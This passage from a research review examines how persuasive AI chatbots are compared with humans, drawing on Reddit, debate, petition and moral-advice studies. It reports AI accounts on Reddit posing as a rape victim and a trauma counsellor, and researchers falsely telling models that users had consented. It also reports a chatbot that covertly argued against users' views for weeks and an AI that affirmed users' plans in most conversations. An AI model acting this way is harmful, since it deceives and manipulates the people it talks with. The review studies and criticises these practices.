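| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI with personal details | 18.0% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% |

These figures don't show that AI was six times as persuasive as people. The researchers randomised posts among the three kinds of AI, but not between AI and humans. Human commenters could reply to any post, including those whose authors would never change their minds. Some presumably wrote a single quick line, whereas the AI wrote 16 drafts for each post and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

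A fairer comparison is with people who comment often and well. The AI given personal details won deltas at a higher rate than 98% of regular commenters who had previously earned at least 30, though those commenters had chosen which posts to answer.

The researchers dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478, fewer than half. If being persuaded makes people more or less likely to delete a post, the results could be too high or too low. The numbers are also small, since the 16.8% represents fewer than 30 deltas if the three groups were about equal in size.

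The false identities are a worse problem for working out whether facts or reasoning persuaded people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who changes her mind because a trauma counsellor describes what patients go through is relying on testimony, and here the testimony was false. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 comments from the experiment, examines how the bots used such identities to gain authority, but nobody can tell how many deltas the bots would have won without them.

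The researchers did not ask anyone for consent, and they broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they falsely told the models that users had given informed consent. They told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the rule, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it.

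Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people on the forum would no longer trust that they were talking to other people. The ethics commission at the researchers' university formally warned the principal investigator, although the university described the risks as minimal in its reply to the moderators. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit considered legal action.

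The researchers who ran the undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit decided not to publish their results, a university spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Only a short summary is available, and it lacks the details that would settle the doubts about the human comparison. The experiment is weak evidence that AI argues better than people, though it does show that AI comments can win concessions from people who aren't in a paid study.

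### A language model in Oxford-style debates

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B against stronger human opponents, 20 experienced debaters, in 100 six-turn debates. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2% of the time, presumably 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

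The raters scored Llama higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence. They scored the two about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. So a 2024 model could compete with skilled humans without seeming to have better evidence or arguments.

A debater can win without changing anyone's mind, but the raters did tend to move towards the side they thought had won, whether the winner was Llama or a human. They may have been persuaded by the better case, or they may have judged a case better because they were already starting to agree with it.

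Around the same time, in the quiz described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had money at stake. But those people were not experts, and nobody had yet compared how well newer models and professionals change political attitudes.

### Crowd workers, canvassers and champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They published the results in June and revised them in November. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people whom an AI or a human tried to persuade. The AI was one of six models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

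The first three experiments were about ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and legalising physician-assisted suicide. They used the standard design, except that either a human or an AI argued for the policy. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a person.

The researchers tried hard to find people who were more persuasive than the AI. They began with a representative sample of British crowd workers, the "random laypeople". To find naturally gifted persuaders, they had another 1,154 crowd workers compete in a four-round tournament and invited roughly the top tenth into the experiment. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international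 competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policies to argue for.

| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
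| 19 canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice, coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Payments per conversation depended on how persuasive people were compared with the AI, which gave them a direct reason to try to match it.

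The AI moved people by 12.9 points on average and beat every group of human persuaders. The coached debaters were 43 of the elite debaters who returned for a second experiment. The 4.1-point gap between them and the AI comes from that experiment alone, in which the AI did slightly better than its overall average.

The researchers estimated how persuasive individual people were, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average. Returning debaters were counted twice, once before coaching and once after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, which was 4 points below the AI in the same experiments. The AI also led on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

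The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among people who knew more). We would expect this if the AI won by telling people things they didn't know, although the difference is modest. The lead was also larger among people who started out opposed to the policy (8.7 points, compared with 3.7). This difference may have less to do with the AI, because people who already agree have less room to move.

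### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap between the debaters and the AI. One was to train the debaters, who spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view. It also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

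After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The gap between AI and the debaters, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The other way was to limit the AI's speed and message length. In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. For the second experiment, the researchers created a version of the AI that waited an average of 92 seconds before replying and aimed for about 51 words per message.

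The models didn't reliably stick to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target length every day to bring the AI's overall average into line with the debaters'. The new target was (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*), where *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of conversations already collected and *M* is the AI's average so far. For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the target for the rest would be (51 − 24)/0.6, or 45 words.

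The difference in persuasiveness between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6. The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one, so the limits removed the AI's whole lead over the debaters.

The constraints also reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Persuadees' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were both fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only six or seven. The constrained AI seemed more human, but this didn't make up for these losses.

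Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage probably comes from how much information it can deliver. Across the groups of human persuaders and versions of the AI, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally) predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This agrees with the earlier British finding on claim density. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

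### Does the tie tell us how well the AI reasons?

The AI kept none of its lead in short messages. We might expect it to have kept some if it had won by reasoning much better than people, so there is no sign here that its reasoning is more persuasive than a champion debater's. This fits with the Oxford-style debates, in which raters thought Llama's arguments were about as good as the humans'.

But tying with these debaters does not suggest weak reasoning. The constrained AI still moved people by almost 10 points, more than any group of humans did without coaching. It also wrote somewhat less than the coached debaters, because its length limit was based on the shorter messages they wrote before coaching.

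The bigger problem is that a shorter message also has less room for reasoning. The limit cut the AI's messages to about a sixth of their usual length, while the number of claims fell to about a third. Unless the constrained conversations had many more messages, each claim had only about half as many words around it, so the limit may have reduced explanation more than facts. The AI could still tell someone that evictions fell after a neighbouring city capped rents, but it had less space to explain why the cap was responsible or to answer an objection.

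Persuadees rated the constrained AI's arguments as both weaker and less informative, and the two ratings fell by the same amount, so they don't show whether argument or information mattered more. The 92-second delay may also have made people lose interest. A further experiment could separate these explanations by letting the AI write 294 words at full speed but limiting it to 12 claims. If the AI still lost its lead, the number of facts would be the likely reason. If it kept most of its lead, longer explanations or faster replies would be more likely reasons for its advantage.

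The debaters' results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters must have had some other advantage, perhaps a better choice of facts, clearer reasoning or a better sense of what was bothering the other person. The AI may therefore win by making many more claims, each less persuasive on average than a skilled human's.

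That would also explain why the coaching helped so little. It encouraged debaters to argue more like the AI, but people can't type 294 words in a second. A library of prepared paragraphs might have helped them more, while still letting them decide what to say and when. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text.

### Accuracy, lasting effects and donations

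Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The people being persuaded could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so they seem to have taken most of the facts on trust.

This is hard to reconcile with the estimate from the earlier British experiments that inaccurate claims added almost nothing to persuasion, although the researchers had not assigned those claims at random.

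In September 2026, the researchers asked the persuadees for their views again, typically ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and five months after it in the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. Human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Someone who had returned to her old opinion could honestly say that the AI hadn't changed her mind, even though it had done so temporarily.

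The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

In the results published in June, the AI increased the average donation by 17 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers increased it by 6 pence. The AI was nearly three times as effective, though this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from zero to 13 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate and got larger donations from those who did. Months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

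It isn't clear that facts brought in the extra money. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers for information about the impact of donations, but the gap was larger for helping them plan how to give and for building up from small commitments, neither of which the AI had been instructed to do. The AI scored higher on all 14 questions, so people who enjoyed the conversation may just have rated everything favourably. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so what changes people's attitudes may not get them to act.

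### Conditions that favoured the AI

These experiments compared AI and humans in typed conversation, where AI's speed matters most. A canvasser on a doorstep can talk much faster than she can type, and can see when someone looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so moving to speech might not help humans much, although reading a speech on video is different from talking with someone in person.

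The chat program also slowed human persuaders down, because they couldn't start typing until the other person had replied.

All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Outside experiments, people often hear political arguments from friends, relatives or colleagues. If the tenant's neighbour tells her that the last rent rise forced him to take a second job, that one fact may persuade her more than 37 facts from a stranger. The AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

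The people being persuaded were paid to take part. A voter at home can stop reading, which matters more for an AI that writes 294 words at a time than for a persuader who writes less. With such voters, an AI limited to a couple of sentences might do as well as one that can write at length. If so, its main advantage over a human campaigner would be that it can write to more people.

Finally, the AI had the information prompt in the first three experiments. This was a reasonable way to test how persuasive AI can be, but it makes the experiments less useful for showing why it persuades. A model told to give many facts will naturally have an advantage that depends on how many it can give. It wasn't told to reason carefully from what the other person already believed, so we don't know whether it would have beaten the debaters that way.

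## When people accept the information but keep their view

In the contest between AI and expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy came to support it after the AI argued for it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the various groups of humans. So about half still did not support the policy after hearing the AI's case, which often included dozens of facts. Some may not have believed the facts. But a person can also believe every fact she hears and hardly change her opinion, because an opinion rests on several beliefs, and some matter much more to her than others.

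### An attitude as a weighted sum

The psychologist Martin Fishbein described the arithmetic in the 1960s and later developed it with Icek Ajzen. Their *expectancy-value model* treats an attitude as a sum of beliefs, each weighted by how much the person cares:

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

*A* is the person's attitude to something, such as a rent cap. Each *b* is how likely she thinks the cap is to have a certain consequence, and the matching *e* is how good or bad she would find that consequence.

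Suppose the tenant opposes the cap and has four consequences in mind. She assigns each one a likelihood from 0 to 1 and a weight from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good). The chatbot gives her eviction figures from several cities, and she believes them all.

| Consequence of the cap | Weight | Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer evictions | +2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
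| Her own rent stays affordable | +8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Builders put up fewer flats | −6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Owners can't set their own prices | −4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| **Attitude** | | | | **−5.0** | **−3.6** |

With these weights, her attitude could range from −10 to +10. Rescaled to 0–100, it has gone from 25 to 32. Her belief about evictions rose by 70 percentage points, while her attitude rose by 7 points, about the effect that many AI experiments report. She still opposes the cap, and she could truthfully say that she learned a lot and didn't change her mind.

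More facts about evictions would barely change her attitude, since even complete certainty about them would raise it by only another 0.2. If her confidence that her own rent would stay affordable rose from 0.5 to 0.7, her attitude would rise by 1.6, more than all the eviction figures added. This could be one reason why extra claims seem to have less and less effect.

Reasoning can change the sum too. An argument might persuade her that builders would keep building, or that owners' freedom to set prices matters less than she thought. It might also add a consideration she had left out, such as the fact that evicted children often have to change schools. So the model gives no general reason to expect facts to persuade people more than reasoning does. It does suggest that a fact will be more persuasive when the chatbot or the listener connects it to something the listener cares about.

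A fact can also give someone reasons both for and against a view. The tenant might conclude from the eviction figures that landlords in those cities couldn't evict a neighbour who played the drums all night. If she dislikes that prospect as much as she likes the fall in evictions, the two cancel out, and an experimenter would find that her beliefs had changed but her attitude hadn't.

A weakness of the model is that attitudes can also shape beliefs. People who already dislike rent caps may, because of that dislike, think builders are likely to leave, and may give that consequence a heavy weight when a researcher asks. The formula would still describe their attitude accurately, but changing their beliefs wouldn't necessarily change that attitude.

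### Corrections that left opinions alone

Well before chatbots, researchers had found that people can accept facts without changing their opinions. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign, reported in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020). They showed people journalistic fact-checks of two misleading claims by Donald Trump, one from his convention speech and one from a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favourably they viewed him.

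A fact-check of a claim Trump made about crime changes what a supporter believes about crime, and perhaps slightly what she believes about his honesty. If she supports him because of his position on taxes or judges, the fact-check doesn't change the beliefs that have the most weight in the formula.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments conducted over 11 years. Americans tend to overestimate how much of the population is foreign-born. Giving them the right figure lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the overestimates may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them. Someone uneasy about immigration may guess a high number, and correcting it would not make them less uneasy.

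These results seem to conflict with the election experiments in Canada and Poland, where chatbots using facts opened a gap of about 10 points between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other. But a fact-checker can only address what the politician said, and people's opinions may not depend on a single immigration statistic. A chatbot can select many facts about a candidate and explain why each one is a reason to vote for him. Stopping the Polish chatbots from tailoring their case to the individual made little difference, so the breadth of the case may matter more than how well it fits each voter.

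The comparison is loose, because AI experiments rarely check whether people believed the facts they read. A good test would have people rate both the policy and the beliefs supporting it, before and after the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, collected ratings like these from 76 people. They model an opinion as depending on a small network of other beliefs, typically three or four. For example, the opinion that social media are making people stupid might depend partly on the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. The researchers used the ratings to test a computer simulation of someone being persuaded, but similar data could show how often a supporting belief changes while the opinion stays the same.

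### People who move and people who don't

Moore and colleagues had people rate their agreement at the start and after every message. GPT-5 argued against each person's initial view, usually for four turns. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one group ended almost where they had started. The other 40 moved about eleven times as far on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved part of the way back.

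The sorting method divides people into groups even if they lie along a continuum, so there may not be two distinct kinds of people. Still, if about half of the participants hardly changed their views, many people could correctly say that the AI's case didn't change their minds.

People were more likely to change their views a lot in conversations with more emotional appeals. That would make sense if emotional appeals change how much people care about a consequence but not how likely they think it is. But the researchers didn't assign the appeals at random, and the AI may have written differently to people who were already changing their minds.

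Some people who keep their view may become less confident in it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the AI could strengthen anyone's attitude. A tenant who still opposes a rent cap, but less confidently, might not think she has changed her mind, and the change might not show up in a rating of how far she agrees with the cap.

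### Four conversations in four weeks

Perhaps people need to hear an argument more than once. For the Talk2AI project, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk with a chatbot once a week for four weeks (*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*). Each person had the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and the same model, one of four, every time. They started by writing at least 50 words about their position, and the conversation then ran for ten rounds.

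After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their original arguments and how much the conversation had altered their views. Their ratings of their arguments were stable, typically changing by about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next, and people who were highly convinced of their original arguments rarely became much less so. Yet many participants said the conversations had altered their views, and ratings between 60 and 90 were especially common.

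Carrillo and colleagues see no contradiction here. They suggest that people can recognise the force of an argument and still keep their position, and they interpret the second rating as a sense of having been influenced, which may or may not come with a lasting change. If they are right, people can wrongly report that AI changed their minds when it mostly impressed them, or that it didn't when their ratings moved.

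However, the study had no control group, and participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation had changed their conviction a lot and the next three had only maintained that change, the ratings would have looked just as stable.

The questions are a problem too. Someone who thinks her original arguments were strong may have heard stronger ones since, so the rating of conviction isn't quite a rating of agreement. The other rating relies on people knowing how much they changed. The researchers also encouraged participants to look for the chatbot's mistakes by offering ready-made replies, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", in the first three rounds. That probably made people harder to persuade than they would be at home.

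The evidence also doesn't support the word "only" in the title. People who trusted language models more reported more change, but they may just be more willing to say that a chatbot influenced them.

### How committed believers resisted the conspiracy chatbot

Sometimes people keep their view because they never accepted the information. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, describe their analysis of transcripts from the 2024 experiments in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. They studied how some people held out against the chatbot and found that resistance played a central role among those most invested in a theory.

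Some of these participants criticised the chatbot itself. One told the chatbot that it couldn't distinguish nuance and believed anything people told it. Another wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A third was less willing than the chatbot to trust official government sources. Wardle and colleagues call this *negative anthropomorphism*, which means attributing human failings, such as gullibility, to a machine and dismissing what it says because of them.

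Dismissing the chatbot as naive about governments is an efficient way for a believer to resist. She can set aside all the official evidence at once, including evidence the chatbot hasn't mentioned yet, without changing any of her likelihoods. To answer it point by point, she would have had to deal with the temperature of the steel, the flight records and everything else.

The remark about sunshine may be closer to the tenant's case. That participant could have accepted many of the chatbot's facts and rejected only the overall picture it built from them. We can't tell from a transcript whether this happened. We also can't tell whether the criticism caused the resistance, since a person may decide to keep their view and only then look for something wrong with whoever is arguing.

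A few quotations can't show how common this is. The 2024 conversations had a large average effect, but some people could still have become more certain of their theory while defending it. Wardle and colleagues list this among the possible harms researchers should assess.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, participants set out to discuss a topic, and the AI spent the whole conversation on it. People who use a chatbot to plan meals and fix spreadsheets don't normally have conversations like that. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use.

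Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a two-way policy question (percentage points) |
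|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The single open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the eight weeks with the covert chatbot. People may have taken the information they wanted from the covert chatbot and ignored the slant, but there are more ordinary explanations. Most people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert group may have read very little argument. What they did read came up while they were doing something else, when they had less reason to think about it. The open conversation also took place at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect presumably had less time to fade, as such effects usually do.

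Researchers could narrow this down by counting how often the policy came up for each person and testing what people remembered. If those who had read a lot of covert argument could recall its facts but hadn't changed their view, that would be good evidence that they accepted the information without being persuaded by it. If they remembered nothing, a lack of exposure would seem more likely.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Their result also helps explain why people's everyday experience with chatbots seems to conflict with the experimental findings. Someone could use a chatbot every day for two months, learn a great deal from it, and correctly report that it had never changed her politics. But we could infer little from her report about how she would respond if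 the chatbot openly argued with her for ten minutes.

### Signing a petition without changing one's mind

So far the question has been whether new information changes what people think of a policy, not what they do about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on action with 14,779 people in Britain. An AI talked with each participant for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

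Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment it also got people to give the organisation an extra 8 pence from their bonus.

The researchers also measured support for the petition, and found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

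These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With so few data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies in the second experiment also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Comparing the prompts directly gives stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. One was the information prompt from the earlier British experiments, which leads a model to include many facts in its case.

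| Effect compared with control | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment (standard deviations) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Signing, first experiment (percentage points) | 12 | 13 |
| Signing, second experiment (percentage points) | 16 | 20 |

In the first experiment, the prompt to use facts about the issue changed attitudes almost three times as much as the other prompts did, but it was no better at getting people to sign. In the second experiment, it was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it produced the fewest signatures of all eight strategies. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model combine all the others, added 23.7 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2, and leading them through a series of small verbal commitments added 20.6.

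Attitudes also changed more in the conditions where participants said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but there was no such relationship with signing.

This may be because the two effects happened to different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who already wants to protect trees may sign without learning anything new about them, because the AI asked her to and showed her where to click. She would be right to say afterwards that the AI didn't change her mind, even though it got her to sign.

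Fishbein and Ajzen's model allows for this, because it calculates a person's attitude to a policy separately from their attitude to acting on it. The likelihood that a signature will achieve anything and the nuisance of getting years of emails from a charity count only toward the second. Likewise, the AI that raised more money than canvassers for Save the Children had instructions to describe what a donation achieves, which is a fact about giving more than about children's needs.

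Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and the participants had just spent several minutes talking with a partner that encouraged them to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to more demanding actions, or to people who aren't paid to take part.

### Advice that people liked and didn't follow

An AI that isn't trying to persuade anyone may not change people's behaviour, even when they find it convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The decision was binding if they won. Some people first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

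Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing, more rational and more trustworthy than the humans' advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations in each case. The AI wrote about eight times as many words, and was more likely to share facts about the charity and to give reasons for what it recommended. But people who had talked with it gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. These differences in giving could easily be due to chance.

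The experiment could have missed a real fall in donations, since the results are compatible with the AI reducing them by as much as £10. The results largely rule out an increase of more than about £1.

The AI seldom gave people anything to resist, so this is a less clear case than it may look of people accepting what an AI tells them and then doing as they please. The AI never openly challenged anyone, and it affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

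The model adapted those suggestions to the person it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues gave it the decision directly, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so a fixed preference would not explain the suggestions. People may have found its advice convincing partly because so much of it agreed with what they already planned to do.

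## Moral questions, where a recommendation may work without reasons

In experiments that compared moral advice from chatbots with and without reasons, adding reasons made no clear difference to how much the advice influenced people. Moral questions are a good test of the idea that people take an AI's word on facts but want reasons for everything else, because nobody can look up whether it is wrong to break a promise to an uncle, for example. If the idea is right, a chatbot that only says to keep the promise should have little influence, and one that also argues for keeping it should have more.

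### Whether to push the man

In the *footbridge dilemma*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path, which would kill him. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people this dilemma and some advice, then asked for their own judgment. The advice was either for or against pushing the man, with or without an argument. Some people thought it came from ChatGPT, and others from a human moral adviser.

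Among those who read ChatGPT's advice to push, 70% approved of pushing when it gave reasons and 77% when it gave none. The difference was not statistically significant. If the eight groups were about equal in size, the true effect of adding reasons could range from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 3. So this argument can't have helped much, though a better one might have.

Reasons didn't make the human adviser's recommendation more persuasive either, so the result doesn't show that people especially resist an AI's reasoning. The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who finds both options terrible may be glad to let anyone else decide.

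The advice came from ChatGPT in December 2022, shortly after its release. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, had already found its moral advice highly inconsistent. A current model would presumably argue better, and it might not recommend pushing at all. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment that put the question to two later OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did 40% of the time.

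The footbridge dilemma is also artificial. Few people will ever face it, so most people lose nothing by adopting a chatbot's answer. They might want better reasons before deciding whether to move a parent into a care home.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who passed comprehension checks, and they don't say how many they excluded. Careless readers seem the most likely to skip an argument, so excluding them should have made reasons look more important. But if the longer messages caused more people to fail the checks, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

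### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell their uncle an old laptop for $200, then discovers it would sell for $300 online.

In the most informative of their three experiments, 663 people in Britain first used a slider to show what they thought the person should do. They then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI (really GPT-4o) questions of their own and got useful answers. Finally, they read its supposed advice on the dilemma, which always favoured the selfish option, and answered again.

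Some people read good reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. Others read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the situation to make the message equally long. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might resent a low price.

| Reasons given | Average movement towards the recommended option (points out of 100) |
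|---|---|
| Good | about 10 |
| None | 7 |
| Absurd | −7 |

Landes and colleagues conclude that recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations without reasons, because the difference was not statistically significant, but their experiment was too small to establish that. The averages they report imply a difference of about 3 points, with a plausible range from −1 to 7. At the top of that range, good reasons would have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

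People were at least reading the advice, since absurd reasons pushed them away from the option it recommended. The researchers hadn't predicted this, so the result needs replicating. They suggest that people ask only whether advice "seems good enough", and defer to it unless something is obviously wrong, much as someone might check a chatbot's draft email only for anything embarrassing before sending it.

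Another possible explanation is that people deferred less and weighed the main reason for themselves. They already knew from the dilemma that the laptop could sell for $300, which is the main reason for selling it online, and the summary in the no-reasons message mentioned it again. The chatbot's good reasons may have added little because they were easy to think of. Similarly, anyone who has read the footbridge dilemma knows that pushing would kill one person and save five.

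This could explain why the AI's opinion alone did so much worse in the conspiracy experiments. Someone who doubts the moon landing doesn't already know about the rod in the flag, so they need the AI's evidence. With a moral dilemma, people often have all the facts but can't decide which consideration matters more, so a recommendation without reasons may be enough to sway them.

A better test would use a reason that is hard to think of but doesn't depend on new facts. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to report a neighbour who is secretly subletting a room. She mentions that her sister has been staying with her for months, but hasn't noticed that this breaks the same clause in the lease. "Don't report him" might have some influence by itself. If the chatbot also pointed out that she is breaking the same clause, it would be reasoning from what she already knew, and this might well influence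 her more than the recommendation.

People's own accounts of the advice were a poor guide to its effect. In the laptop experiment, participants rated the good reasons higher and more often said those reasons had made them rethink, but the good reasons didn't move their answers detectably further. Participants also mostly denied that the AI had affected their answers. In the earlier footbridge research, Krügel and colleagues also found that people underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them.

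The source of the advice mattered little. In another of Landes and colleagues' experiments, 189 people read advice on six everyday dilemmas, supposedly from either ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, and this effect did not clearly differ between the two advisers. In four dissertation studies, Wolff also found that AI and human moral advice had similar effects.

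### Counterarguments and older adults

It may be harder for a chatbot to change someone's answer than to influence it before she has decided. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 Japanese students and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants judged the footbridge dilemma and the *switch dilemma*, in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley from five people onto one. For each dilemma, they then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and answered again. The arguments made logical points from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals.

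| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

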